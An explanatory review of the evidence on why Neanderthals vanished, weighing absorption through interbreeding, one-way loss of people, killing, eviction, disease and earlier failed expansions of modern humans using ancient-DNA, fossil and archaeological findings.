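Modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped in Europe for about 7,000 years, counting from the modern humans at Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria. For interbreeding to have absorbed the Neanderthals in that time, modern human genes would have had to replace close to 2% of the Neanderthal gene pool each generation. At 0.5%, a quarter of it would have remained. In France and northern Spain, where the overlap lasted at most 2,900 years, the rate would have had to be at least 4.5%. These rates are not absurd, since a rate of 4.5% means that a Neanderthal band of 40 took in about two modern humans a generation.

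### No sign of dilution in late Neanderthals

If dilution were the main cause, late Neanderthals should have had a lot of modern human DNA. The Neanderthal woman from Goyet in Belgium lived about 45,000 years ago, some 2,000 years after modern humans reached Bulgaria. At about the time she lived, modern humans were also at Ranis in Germany, roughly 500 kilometres from her cave. If modern human DNA had replaced 0.5% of Neanderthal DNA each generation over those 2,000 years, a third of her DNA would have come from modern humans. Even one modern human ancestor six generations back would have left her with about 1.6%, in pieces many millions of letters long, which geneticists could hardly miss in a genome of this quality.

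They found no recent modern human ancestry in her or in the other Neanderthals from Belgium and France. In 2018 Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues had likewise found none in five late Neanderthals. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *If Neanderthals mated with early modern humans, why does their genome show* (2018), four of the five were born after modern humans arrived. Alba Bossoms Mesa told Live Science that there is still no confirmed case of a Neanderthal with a recent modern human ancestor.

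The sample is small. Bossoms Mesa's team identified at least 11 people from the last 12,000 years or so of Neanderthal life. Even if a fifth of the region's Neanderthals had a recent modern human ancestor, a random sample of 11 would include none of them about 9% of the time. So the genomes don't rule out occasional newcomers, but dilution would have given nearly everyone some modern human ancestry.

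The dilution paper acknowledges the problem and suggests that mixing was uneven. Anyone still recognisable as a Neanderthal 40,000 years ago would have belonged to a rare isolated group, since the others would already have looked genetically modern. But steady dilution should also have produced many people with 30, 50 or 70% Neanderthal DNA, and researchers have not found them. Among the modern humans sequenced from this period, Oase 1 has the most Neanderthal DNA, at 6 to 9%.

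### A one-way loss of people

Day reports that the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer suggested Neanderthals may have lost fertile members to modern human bands, while modern humans rarely joined theirs. This would have shrunk the Neanderthal bands and left the remaining Neanderthals with no modern human ancestors, which is what the genomes show.

Carles Lalueza-Fox, a geneticist not involved in the Belgian study, told Live Science that modern humans may have accepted children of mixed parentage while Neanderthals did not. A 2025 study suggested a possible biological explanation, that different versions of a gene active in red blood cells might have caused women of mixed ancestry to miscarry. Or the pattern may be regional, since the Institute of Natural Sciences' *No signs of genetic poverty among the last Neandertals of North-Western Europe* (2026) points out that the two groups may have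 had children together mainly elsewhere.

Losing a small share of their women to modern human groups in each generation would have been enough to make Neanderthals die out. Suppose each Neanderthal band has ten women of childbearing age, one of them leaves in each generation, and the others have no extra children to make up for it. A population of 10,000 would die out in about 90 generations, or less than 2,500 years. But over that time about 5,000 women would have joined modern humans. If their descendants survived, later Europeans should have much more Neanderthal DNA than people elsewhere.

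*Our Tangled Family Tree* reports that East Asians have 8 to 20% more Neanderthal DNA than Europeans, or about 2.2 to 2.4% of the genome compared with 2%. Farmers from the Near East with less Neanderthal ancestry later moved into Europe and lowered the European figure, so living people are not the best test of absorption. But hunter-gatherers who lived in Europe long before those farmers had only about 3%, like the woman from Zlatý kůň. A one-way loss of Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens* groups could therefore have emptied Europe of Neanderthals only if most of those who left joined groups like the one at Oase, or had few surviving descendants.

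### What 2% implies about how many joined

If *N* Neanderthals join *M* modern humans and everyone has the same number of children, the Neanderthal share of the mixed population's DNA is *N*/(*N* + *M*). A share of 2% means one Neanderthal for every 49 modern humans.

Natural selection complicates the calculation because it removed some of the Neanderthal DNA. People who inherited more of the Neanderthals' slightly harmful mutations had fewer surviving children. In 2016, Harris and Nielsen estimated the burden of these mutations and showed that it alone could explain why Neanderthal DNA is scarce near genes, without any special incompatibility between the two groups. Most of the loss came in the first generations, when Neanderthal segments were so long that nearly every one included a harmful mutation, and selection removed the harmless DNA along with it.

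The ancient genomes support this timing. Some large regions of the genome contain no Neanderthal DNA in any living person. Manjusha Chintalapati explains in AZoLifeSciences' *Ancient DNA Reveals Neandertal Gene Flow into Modern Humans* (2024) that people who lived 45,000 to 30,000 years ago already had these gaps.

Researchers disagree about how much Neanderthal DNA was lost. Ivan Juric and colleagues estimated in 2016 an original share of a little over 3%. They inferred this from how Neanderthal DNA becomes scarcer near genes, a method that could miss losses spread evenly across the genome in the first few generations. Khan reports that geneticists generally assume an original share closer to 10%, and that David Reich has mentioned 20% as a high estimate. The table shows how many Neanderthals each figure implies.

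| Original Neanderthal share | Joining 10,000 modern humans | Joining 100,000 modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 204 | 2,041 |
| 3.4% | 352 | 3,520 |
| 10% | 1,111 | 11,111 |
| 20% | 2,500 | 25,000 |

If there were 10,000 Neanderthals in all, the second column implies that between 2% and 25% of them joined. In the third column, a share of 10% would require all of them to have joined. A small percentage of Neanderthal ancestry today is therefore compatible with complete absorption if modern humans were numerous enough. This is the best argument left for Smith's model.

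The smaller population is more likely, because most of the interbreeding took place in the shared ancestral population of all non-Africans, whose effective size was probably a few thousand at most. Its descendants then spread across the rest of the Neanderthal range but kept little DNA from any later interbreeding. If a first contribution of 10% left 2% after selection, a second 10% contribution in Europe would have left roughly another 2%, giving early European hunter-gatherers about twice as much Neanderthal DNA as their relatives in Asia.

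Expanding populations also tend to absorb a lot of local DNA. The first settlers in each new area are few, so even a handful of local partners makes up a large share of their descendants' ancestry, and those descendants go on to settle the next area. Reich simulated this for a much earlier expansion. In his main simulation, women were only 15% as likely to choose a given man from the other group as one from their own, yet after a hundred generations more than half of the newcomers' ancestry was typically local. By comparison, 2% or even 10% looks very low. Either the two groups mostly avoided each other, or few children of both groups survived to have children.

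### Which sex crossed between the groups

If Neanderthal men had children with modern human women, the Neanderthal bands would have lost few births. Losing women to modern human groups would have damaged the bands far more. Recent evidence points to pairings between Neanderthal men and modern human women, though it comes from an earlier meeting of the two lineages.

Living people have almost no Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome. This may be because the Neanderthals who interbred with modern humans were mostly men, who have one X chromosome to pass on where women have two. Natural selection could also have removed the DNA. To distinguish between these explanations, Alexander Platt and colleagues examined the DNA that Neanderthals had received from early modern humans about 250,000 years ago. *Interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans was strongly sex biased* (2026) reports that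 the share of modern human DNA was 62% higher on Neanderthals' X chromosomes than on their other chromosomes.

In *Cultural and social drivers of human genetic variation*, Platt and Tishkoff (2026) doubt that selection was responsible for the pattern on the X chromosome. If the two groups' X chromosomes had worked badly together, Neanderthals should also have lost modern human DNA from theirs, but they have an excess of it. If Neanderthal X chromosomes had been full of harmful mutations, selection should have favoured modern human DNA most strongly in and around genes, but the excess is mainly between genes. They conclude that the couples were mostly Neanderthal men and modern human women.

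The excess is surprisingly large, though. Women carry two-thirds of all X chromosomes and half of the other chromosomes. Even if every modern human who contributed DNA had been a woman, a single round of interbreeding would have made the share of modern human DNA only a third higher on the X than on the other chromosomes. A mating preference that persisted over many generations could raise it further, and Platt's team considers this a simpler explanation than differences in migration. Lewis notes that the reason for such a preference is unclear.

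Reich finds the evidence "not compelling". Estimates of modern human ancestry are even higher on four other chromosomes than on the X, and the methods for finding this DNA miss a lot of it, probably at different rates on different chromosomes. Couples 250,000 years ago are also weak evidence about couples 47,000 years ago. The absence of Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA in living people is consistent with the Neanderthal parents having been fathers, but a few maternal lineages could just as well have died out by chance.

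### Denisovans

Modern humans interbred with Denisovans on several occasions. Geneticists can tell because Denisovan segments in living people match the genome from Denisova Cave to different degrees. In 2018 Sharon Browning and colleagues found two sets of segments in East Asians, one that matches that genome closely and one that matches it less well. Papuans have only the second kind. A year later Guy Jacobs and colleagues reported that the Papuan segments come from two Denisovan populations, which had separated hundreds of thousands of years earlier.

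The Ayta Magbukon of the Philippines have the highest known share of Denisovan DNA. Maximilian Larena and colleagues reported in 2021 that the Ayta Magbukon have 30 to 40% more of it than Papuans and Aboriginal Australians. People in mainland Asia have far less.

Some of the inherited DNA was useful. At high altitude, most people's bodies make many more red blood cells, which thickens the blood and can cause dangerous complications in pregnancy. Most Tibetans have a version of the gene EPAS1, inherited from Denisovans, that limits this response. Neanderthals passed on variants that affect immunity, skin colour and metabolism, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Unraveling Human History* (2024). *A Gene Variant Inherited From Neanderthals Might Affect Modern Humans' Brain Size* (Hashemi, 2026) describes another variant, which about 20% of people of European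 ancestry carry. It is associated with a smaller visual region of the brain and a risk of schizophrenia up to nearly 10% lower.

Denisova 11, who had a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father, is the clearest evidence that two populations can interbreed without merging. She was at least 13 when she died about 90,000 years ago. Viviane Slon and colleagues found in 2018 that her father also had Neanderthal ancestors, hundreds of generations back, so her family tree includes at least two separate episodes of interbreeding. Geneticists had sequenced only a handful of people from Denisova Cave when they found her, which suggests that such children were not very rare where the groups met. Yet Neanderthals and Denisovans were still genetically distinct more than 400,000 years after they separated. Modern humans and Neanderthals could also have had children together for thousands of years without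 becoming one people.

### Whether a population survives if its DNA does

The geneticist Joshua Akey thinks "extinct" is the wrong word for Neanderthals because modern humans absorbed them, according to Space Daily's *We tend to think of Neanderthals as a species that went extinct* (2026). There is far more Neanderthal DNA today than there ever was when Neanderthals were alive. More than six billion people have about 2% each, which adds up to the equivalent of some 120 million complete Neanderthal genomes.

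But living people mostly carry copies of the same Neanderthal fragments. In 2014 Benjamin Vernot and Akey pieced together about 20% of the Neanderthal genome from the DNA of 665 living people. Larger samples recover more, but natural selection has removed some parts from everyone. No living person has a Neanderthal's build or face, and no skill or custom that we can identify as Neanderthal has been passed down to people today.

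DNA also doesn't reliably show which group survived. In Reich's account of Neanderthal origins, the newcomers took over the land and kept their own tools, but little of their DNA survived. The reverse happened to the Neanderthals of 40,000 years ago, some of whose DNA survived in a society that was not theirs.

Some Neanderthals had descendants, which is a stronger form of survival than leaving fragments of DNA. Those who joined the ancestors of today's non-Africans may have lived among people who treated them as family, and their children had as much of a future as anyone's. People who see merging with AI as a way for humanity to survive have something like this in mind. But interbreeding did not help the Neanderthals who stayed in their own bands. The woman from Goyet had no detectable modern human relatives, and her population disappeared within a few thousand years of her death.

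## The case for killing and disease

Meetings between Neanderthals and modern humans could also have ended in killing or infection. Killing is plausible partly because it is so common among humans. Ethnographers have recorded deadly raids between neighbouring groups on several continents. *A Bioarchaeological Perspective on the History of Violence* (Walker, 2001) reviews injuries on ancient skeletons and finds violence throughout the history of our species, including mass killings and widespread cannibalism.

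Archaic humans killed each other too. At Sima de los Huesos in northern Spain, about 430,000 years ago, someone struck an early member of the Neanderthal lineage twice on the forehead with the same object. *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene* (Sala, Arsuaga and colleagues, 2015) concludes that either blow would probably have been fatal. It would be surprising if *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, who wanted the same valleys for thousands of years, never killed each other.

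Whether killing made the Neanderthals disappear depends partly on what kind it was. War, meaning repeated attacks by organised groups, should have left mass graves. Occasional killing, such as an ambush, would leave scattered skeletons with wounds. Driving Neanderthals off their land need not leave any wounds, because a band too frightened to hunt in the best valley goes hungry without a fight.

### Three possible victims

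The best-known possible case of killing is Shanidar 3, a Neanderthal man aged 40 to 50 from Shanidar Cave in Iraqi Kurdistan. A sharp point cut a deep groove in his left ninth rib. New bone had grown along the edges, so he lived for several weeks afterwards. Sala and colleagues consider it unclear whether the wound killed him.

In 2009 Steven Churchill and his colleagues tried to identify the weapon that wounded Shanidar 3. They used a crossbow to fire stone points at set speeds into pig carcasses, whose skin and ribs are probably about as tough as a Neanderthal's. Time reports that blows with the force of a thrusting spear smashed the ribs. Low-energy blows, like those of a light thrown weapon, left marks more like the single cut on Shanidar 3. The point that made that cut entered at a downward angle of about 45 degrees, which *Prehistoric Cold Case Hints of Interspecies Homicide* (2009)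 describes as consistent with a thrown weapon hitting a standing man. Churchill's team believed that modern humans had light projectiles and Neanderthals used hand-held spears, so they concluded that the attacker was most likely a modern human.

The experiment is reasonable evidence about the energy of the blow, but much weaker evidence about who delivered it. John Hawks objected that a Neanderthal weapon could have made the wound, according to Scientific American's *Homo Sapiens Fingered in Neandertal Cold Case*. A downward stab at a sitting or crouching man could produce the same angle. Many scholars also think the Neanderthal died before modern humans returned to the region, according to *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*. Live Science's *Human Stabbed a Neanderthal, Evidence Suggests* puts his death between 75,000 and 50,000 years ago.

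A second wounded Neanderthal from the same cave suggests that the first one's attacker need not have been a modern human. *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual* (Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a round hole about 15 millimetres wide in the shoulder blade of Shanidar A, who lived 75,000 to 70,000 years ago. The weapon, probably a wooden spear, went in through the front of the chest and would have killed quickly. The team can't tell whether this was a hunting accident or an attack. But Neanderthals are the only people known from the area at that time, so another Neanderthal was apparently responsible.

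The timing fits better for the young man from Saint-Césaire in western France, who lived when modern humans were already in the region. Someone hit him on the top of the head with a sharp implement. He survived, probably because others looked after him, and the wound healed. According to Scientific American's *Conflict and Care among the Neandertals*, Christoph Zollikofer and his colleagues think the attacker probably belonged to the man's own group, because most encounters in social species take place within groups. This argument isn't strong, because meetings between strangers, though rare, may be far more likely to turn violent. Still, nothing about the wound points to a modern human attacker.

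A child's jaw from Les Rois in southwestern France once looked like the most direct evidence of killing. In 2009 Fernando Ramirez Rozzi and his colleagues reported that it had cut marks and some Neanderthal features. The same site had Aurignacian tools and the jaw of a modern human child. The cuts suggested that someone had removed the tongue, and one interpretation was that modern humans had eaten a Neanderthal child. Francesco d'Errico, a member of the team, told reporters that one set of cut marks "does not make a complete case for cannibalism", according to Discover. He suggested that people might have found the jaw and taken its teeth for a necklace.

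The child was probably not a Neanderthal. Archaeology's *Paleolithic Child's Teeth Reexamined* (2026) reports that Jérôme Isle de Beauchaine and his colleagues found thick enamel and flat-fronted incisors, both typical of modern humans. The teeth also have a few Neanderthal-like traits, but Isle de Beauchaine attributes every human bone at the site to modern humans. The teeth are about 30,000 years old, some 10,000 years younger than the last securely dated Neanderthals. Les Rois therefore no longer supports the case for killing.

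### The butchered Neanderthals of Goyet

The evidence of harm is much stronger at Goyet, a cave in Belgium. Between about 45,000 and 41,000 years ago, people there cut the flesh from Neanderthal bones, broke them open for marrow, and used some of the fragments to sharpen stone tools. They treated horse and reindeer bones the same way. *Neandertal cannibalism and Neandertal bones used as tools in Northern Europe* (2016) presents food as the simplest explanation.

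*Stable isotopes reveal patterns of diet and mobility in the last Neandertals* later found that the Goyet victims, unlike the Neanderthals from nearby Spy, had not lived locally. The evidence was the sulphur in their bones, which reflects where their food came from. *Highly selective cannibalism in the Late Pleistocene of Northern Europe* (Cosnefroy, Crevecoeur and colleagues, 2025) identified at least six individuals: four women or adolescent girls, a child and a newborn boy. The newborn's one surviving bone has no cut marks. The women averaged about 152 centimetres tall, compared with 163 for Neanderthals generally, and were not close relatives. The team infers that the attackers chose women and children from a neighbouring region, perhaps to weaken a rival group.

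Cosnefroy and colleagues calculated that random deaths would produce this exact mix of women, men and children at most 1.8% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence that the victims were selected, because any exact mix of six people is fairly unlikely. If women and men die in equal numbers, four adults will all be women about 6% of the time. Butchery also doesn't prove murder, but the idea that starving people ate their own dead would not explain why all the victims came from elsewhere.

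Researchers can't identify the eaters. The 2016 study favoured Neanderthals because no modern humans were known in the region at the time. That argument weakened once researchers found modern human remains of similar age at Ranis, since Goyet has slight traces of the tool tradition found there. Cosnefroy and colleagues still think Neanderthals more likely. Neanderthals elsewhere used human bones to sharpen tools, but nobody has found such bones at later modern human sites in Europe. Cannibalism at those sites usually involved funeral customs or rituals. But the sites are thousands of years younger than Ranis, so they are a poor guide to what its inhabitants did.

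If Neanderthals were responsible, modern humans could still have contributed. Cosnefroy and colleagues suggest that the arrival of modern humans increased competition for land, which could have set Neanderthal groups against each other.

### Counting skull injuries

A few famous skeletons can't show how violent life was in general. *Similar cranial trauma prevalence among Neanderthals and Upper Palaeolithic modern humans* (Beier, Anthes and colleagues, 2018) tested whether Neanderthals had more head injuries than modern humans, as many researchers believed. The study compared 836 skull bones from 204 individuals, according to Gizmodo, and allowed for better-preserved skulls being more likely to show injuries. It found similar rates in both groups, with more injuries among men than women in each.

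The groups differed only among individuals who died before 30, with Neanderthals having more head injuries than modern humans. A healed fracture doesn't show when it happened, so *Same but different* suggests that Neanderthals may have been injured earlier in life, or that injured Neanderthals may have been more likely to die young.

The study is good evidence against the idea that Neanderthals led unusually dangerous lives, but it doesn't measure violence between them and modern humans. A fall can leave fractures similar to those from a club, and a spear in the belly leaves no fracture. Most of the modern humans in the comparison lived after the Neanderthals had gone, and many of the Neanderthals lived before modern humans arrived, so the average could hide an increase in attacks during the Neanderthals' last few centuries.

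### How much killing the bones could hide

Killing could have wiped out the Neanderthals and left almost no trace. A loss of 9% per generation over 100 generations would have been enough. If modern humans caused that entire loss by killing Neanderthals who could still have had children, they would have killed one member of a band of 25 about every 12 years.

About one Neanderthal in 11 would then have died this way. If a third of the killings marked a bone, 3% of skeletons would have such a mark, and a sample of 20 fairly complete skeletons would have a 54% chance of including none. Most late Neanderthals are known from only a few bones or teeth, so the real chance of missing the evidence is higher. Even if archaeologists found such a wound, they might not be able to tell who inflicted it. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence against occasional killing, but there is also no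 positive evidence that such killing mattered.

War should be easier to detect. Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined the remains of 61 people buried at Jebel Sahaba in the Nile valley near the end of the last ice age (*New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, 2021). They found more than 100 wounds that earlier researchers had missed. Some of the wounds had healed, so the violence can't all have happened in one battle. At Els Trocs in the Spanish Pyrenees, attackers shot early farmers in the head with arrows and beat adults and children, according to *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees*.

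Nobody has found anything similar from the time when Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped. Human remains of that age are scarce, so the lack of evidence isn't decisive. But a war of extermination also fits badly with an overlap of thousands of years. Finding a group of Neanderthals who died together, with modern human weapon points in their bones, would prove one massacre. Several such sites, in different regions and from the centuries when Neanderthals were disappearing, would make killing a serious candidate for the main cause.

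Eviction is the hardest to detect, because the bones of an evicted band would look the same as those of a band that lost its food in peaceful competition. It may also have been the most effective. In the competition equations, *a* is the effect of one modern human on the Neanderthals' food supply, relative to the effect of one Neanderthal. If both groups merely eat the same food, *a* is at most about 1. People who keep others off a hunting ground deny them more food than they eat themselves, so *a* could be higher. At 1.5, modern humans could have excluded the Neanderthals even if the area could feed only 70% as many modern humans as Neanderthals. Neanderthals could have defended land too. If both groups did so strongly enough, the established group would have had the advantage under the equations, and newcomers would have needed large numbers to break in.

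### Disease

Modern humans could also have killed Neanderthals unintentionally, by infecting them with new diseases. The two lineages had lived mostly apart for hundreds of thousands of years and had probably adapted to different infections. When Europeans reached the Americas, their diseases killed huge numbers of people who had no resistance. Disease can also travel ahead of the people who brought it, so in principle it could have wiped out Neanderthals in places modern humans had not yet reached.

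Greenbaum, Getz and colleagues (2019), in *Disease transmission and introgression can explain the long-lasting contact zone*, used this idea to explain why the boundary between modern humans and Neanderthals stayed in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, for tens of thousands of years. Modern humans had reached the region by 180,000 to 120,000 years ago. When they later spread across Eurasia, they did so within a few thousand years.

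In the model, each group starts with a number of unfamiliar diseases that it can catch from the other. An infected person passes a disease on at one rate within their own group and at a lower rate to the other group, and recovers or dies at a third rate. With the starting values in the main example, each infected person infects (0.05 + 0.01) ÷ 0.045 = 1.33 others at first. In the standard equations for epidemics, the share *F* of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

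*F* = 1 − e^(−1.33*F*)

which gives about 45%. People respond by avoiding contact, both with the other group and with other bands of their own. If they cut their contacts by a quarter, each infected person infects only one other, and large epidemics stop.

Greenbaum and colleagues argue that neither group could then expand into the other's land. The little contact that remained still led to some interbreeding, which passed on genes for resistance. As resistance spread, the number of dangerous diseases slowly fell, and eventually the barrier disappeared.

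The two groups may not have reached that point at the same time. In another run, modern humans face 60 new diseases and Neanderthals 100, on the reasoning that the tropics have more diseases than colder regions. Modern humans suffer less, so they keep up more contact and acquire resistance genes faster, which widens the gap. They can then expand while the Neanderthals are still vulnerable. Neanderthals far from the Levant would have had no resistance.

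This is a plausible account of the delay, but its central assumptions are untested. The model leaves out geography and assumes that people within each group mix evenly, so the fixed boundary is the researchers' interpretation of low contact. Nobody knows which diseases either group carried. The comparison with the Americas is also doubtful, because many of the worst diseases there, such as smallpox and measles, need large populations to keep circulating. In small, scattered bands, they would soon have run out of people to infect. Infections that persist in one person for years could have survived, but they usually kill more slowly.

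Genetic evidence supports only part of the idea. Living people carry Neanderthal variants of immune genes that natural selection favoured, which suggests that modern humans met new diseases in Eurasia. But Live Science reports that there is no genetic evidence that modern humans' diseases killed off the Neanderthals. Late Neanderthals from Belgium and France had no modern human DNA. This fits the model, since they would have inherited no resistance, but it could equally mean that they rarely met anyone who could infect them.

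The teeth of late Neanderthals could provide better evidence, because teeth sometimes preserve DNA from microbes that were in the blood at death. The case for disease would be much stronger if several late Neanderthals had died infected with a microbe whose closest relatives were African, and earlier Neanderthals had not carried it.

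## Why earlier modern humans did not displace Neanderthals

An explanation of the replacement also has to account for when it happened. Modern humans met Neanderthals more than 100,000 years before the Neanderthals disappeared, but gained no lasting ground for most of that time. In the Near East, Neanderthals even moved into areas where modern humans had lived. If modern humans had a built-in advantage, such as a better brain, it is hard to see why that advantage took so long to have an effect.

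### Apidima and Misliya

The length of the delay depends partly on two disputed fossils. The older is the back of a skull from Apidima, a group of coastal caves in southern Greece. It was found beside a second, more complete skull in a block of cemented rubble in a cave ceiling. Katerina Harvati's team identified the partial skull as an early modern human at least 210,000 years old and the more complete one as a Neanderthal about 170,000 years old. Other researchers think that both were Neanderthals of the same age and that people placed the skulls there in a ritual.

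In *Middle Pleistocene Funerary Ritual at Apidima*, Harvati, Roditi and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the two skulls were placed in the cave as part of a funerary ritual. The skulls lay in a fissure more than 2.5 metres above the cave floor, among rocks, turtle shell and animal teeth that had probably come down from a cave above. The rubble hardened about 164,000 years ago, so everything in it is at least that old. The uranium in the Neanderthal skull matches the uranium in the rubble, but the other skull took up its uranium earlier and in different surroundings.

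This is good evidence that the two skulls have different histories, but it doesn't show what kind of human the older one was, because its face is missing and nobody has recovered DNA. *Enigmatic skull may be the oldest modern human outside Africa* (Wei-Haas, 2019) reports that the palaeoanthropologist Juan Luis Arsuaga doubts it is *Homo sapiens*. If it is, *Homo sapiens* had entered a region where Neanderthals already lived. *New Middle Pleistocene Hominin Dental Remains From Velika Balanica, Serbia* reports Neanderthal teeth from the Balkans that are about 300,000 years old.

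The other fossil is an upper jaw from Misliya Cave in Israel, which *The earliest modern humans outside Africa* (2018) dates to between 194,000 and 177,000 years ago. Sharp and Paces (2018), in *Comment on "The earliest modern humans outside Africa"*, object that this date relies on a misreading of the uranium measurements, which in their view show only that the jaw is older than 60,000 to 70,000 years. The jaw could still be as old as first proposed, and its discoverers also dated burnt flints from the same layers to roughly that age. But using the flints to date the jaw requires showing that it belongs with them.

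Excluding the Apidima and Misliya fossils, the oldest known modern humans outside Africa are those from Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel, who lived 120,000 to 90,000 years ago. The final expansion began about 50,000 years ago, so the delay would be roughly 70,000 years instead of up to 160,000.

### The Near East changes hands

Early modern humans like those of Skhul and Qafzeh lived in Israel before Neanderthals did. Archaeologists assumed the reverse until new dates came out in the late 1980s. According to *The first Neanderthal remains from an open-air Middle Palaeolithic site*, Neanderthals lived in the region from about 80,000 to 55,000 years ago, and modern humans were there again from 55,000 years ago. Those Neanderthals include the ones found in Kebara and Amud caves.

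In Discover's *When Neanderthals Replaced Us*, the archaeologist John Shea attributes the modern humans' retreat to the climate. He says the slender people of Skhul and Qafzeh were better at losing heat than at making it, while the stocky Neanderthals were built for cold. "It got cold, and humans retreated." No evidence shows that Neanderthals drove them out, and the dates leave a gap of about 10,000 years in which the modern humans could have died out or left on their own.

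Even so, the long stay at Skhul and Qafzeh is hard to reconcile with modern humans having a constant advantage. For modern humans to replace Neanderthals in Europe later, their population only had to grow about 0.13% a year faster. Over 30,000 years, a tenth of that difference would have multiplied the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals by about 50 (e^3.9). If the two groups were neighbours for that long, modern humans are unlikely to have had even this small an advantage. The argument is weaker if the fossils come from a few short visits, which the dates can't exclude.

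The two groups also lived much alike, making similar tools, using caves in similar ways and burying their dead. *The Cave That Rewrites Who We Are* (2026) describes the first published research on Tinshemet Cave in central Israel, where archaeologists have found the remains of five early humans who lived 110,000 to 100,000 years ago. The researchers conclude that Neanderthals and modern humans in the region interacted and shared technology, ways of life and burial customs.

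The groups may have shared tools because one learned from the other or because both inherited the same methods. Toolmakers in the region often used the centripetal Levallois method, striking flakes from all around the edge of a stone towards its centre so that the next flake would have the shape they wanted. Prévost and Zaidner (2020), in *New insights into early MIS 5 lithic technological behavior in the Levant*, report this method in East Africa 300,000 years ago and in the Near East by 130,000 years ago. Migrants may have brought it from Africa, but archaeologists still debate how similar the African and Near Eastern versions are.

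The groups may also have interbred. Tel Aviv University's *Earliest Evidence of Neanderthal–Homo sapiens Interbreeding Found in Israel* describes a child from Skhul as a mixture of the two, based on the shape of the skull, the inner ear and the blood vessels around the brain. This evidence is only suggestive without DNA, because both groups varied a lot in shape.

Even when modern humans eventually replaced Neanderthals, nothing visibly changed at one cave in southern Turkey. *Long-term cultural continuity across the Neanderthal–modern human sequence at Üçağızlı II Cave* (Baykara, Turan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neanderthals lived there from 77,000 to 59,000 years ago and modern humans from 59,000 to 47,000 years ago. Both got their food in the same ways, made Mousterian tools and brought home the same kinds of shells, which they didn't eat. Modern humans therefore lived there for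 12,000 years without any new tool that archaeologists can recognise. They could still have had better clothing or more allies, which would leave little trace.

Scientific American's *Modern Humans in the Levant* argued that biology cannot explain the later cultural revolution, because modern humans and Neanderthals had lived in similar ways at the Mount Carmel caves for 60,000 years. This argument counts only against abilities that modern humans already had at Skhul, so an ability that evolved later could still explain the revolution.

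### Early contact in Neanderthal DNA

DNA supports the longer delay without relying on the Apidima or Misliya fossils. Reich cites estimates that the Neanderthal and modern human populations separated at least 694,000 years ago, but that their mitochondrial DNA separated later, 495,000 to 387,000 years ago, as did their Y chromosomes, 433,000 to 346,000 years ago. Massilani and colleagues got a similar date for the Y chromosomes, about 395,000 years ago, and estimated that the interbreeding that brought modern human DNA into Neanderthals happened around 200,000 years ago.

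These newcomers supplied about 5% of the Neanderthals' nuclear DNA but all of their mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes, which is puzzling. If only chance is at work, a lineage's probability of eventually replacing all others equals its starting share. For a single contribution of 5%, the probability that both the mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosomes would take over is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

Natural selection could have helped newer lineages replace the Neanderthals' older ones, which came from a smaller population that would have collected more harmful mutations. But when Reich simulated this for mitochondrial DNA, the mutations seemed to build up too slowly to produce the disadvantage of about 5% that his model needed. He prefers his idea that Neanderthals began as an expanding population from the modern human side. If he is right, an early expansion did succeed, and later modern humans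 replaced their own distant relatives.

In *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans* (2024), Li, Comi and colleagues looked for modern human DNA in Neanderthals more directly. They first searched the genomes of 2,000 living people for stretches that match Neanderthals. In people outside Africa, most of these stretches came from Neanderthals. In Africans, many of the matches lay where a Neanderthal's two copies of the genome differed unusually often. This would be expected if Neanderthals had inherited those stretches from modern humans, whose DNA was more varied.

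By this method, the genome of the Neanderthal woman from Denisova Cave is 3.7% modern human DNA, and that of the woman from Vindija, in Croatia, is 2.5%. *Outstanding questions in the study of archaic hominin admixture*, a 2018 review, cites a range of 0.1 to 2%, while Reich cites studies that found about 5%. Li's team also found two periods of interbreeding, which Smithsonian Magazine's *Early Humans Migrated Out of Africa Several Times, DNA Study Suggests* dates to 250,000–200,000 and 120,000–100,000 years ago. The second overlaps with the time of the people at Skhul and Qafzeh, but nobody has DNA from them to show that they were the ones who interbred with Neanderthals.

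The finding also lowers the estimated size of the Neanderthal population by about 20%. Modern human DNA makes a Neanderthal's two copies of the genome differ more, which makes the population look larger than it was. Joshua Akey, who led the research, takes the lower estimate as support for the view that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals. In Princeton University's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*, he compares modern humans to waves slowly eroding a beach.

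The evidence for a smaller Neanderthal population is convincing, but the evidence that interbreeding with modern humans eroded it is less so. The woman from Vindija lived some 70,000 years after the woman from Denisova Cave, yet has less modern human DNA. Two people who lived thousands of kilometres apart are a poor test, but the late Neanderthals of Belgium and France, some of whom lived after the woman from Vindija, also show no sign of a new wave of interbreeding. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found stretches of possible modern human DNA in four of ten late Neanderthals, and the longest was less than half the length they would expect from recent interbreeding.

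### A short stay at Grotte Mandrin

Modern humans may also have failed to displace Neanderthals in France. At Grotte Mandrin, in the Rhône valley, a layer of small stone points and blades called the Neronian lies between layers with Neanderthal remains. *The three waves* dates it to between 56,800 and 51,700 years ago and attributes it to modern humans. Neanderthals had left at most a year before modern humans arrived. The excavators could measure the gap because fires left soot on the cave walls and thin films of mineral then sealed each layer of soot. Five more layers with Mousterian tools and Neanderthal teeth lie above the Neronian, so Neanderthals returned and kept using the cave.

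If this is right, modern humans reached western Europe some 10,000 years before they settled there permanently, but did not stay the first time. The evidence for this early presence is thin, consisting mainly of one child's tooth, which researchers identified by its shape, and tools that resemble ones from the Near East. *The ecology, subsistence and diet of ~45,000-year-old Homo sapiens at Ilsenhöhle*, a study of the people of Ranis, still treats the French claim as preliminary.

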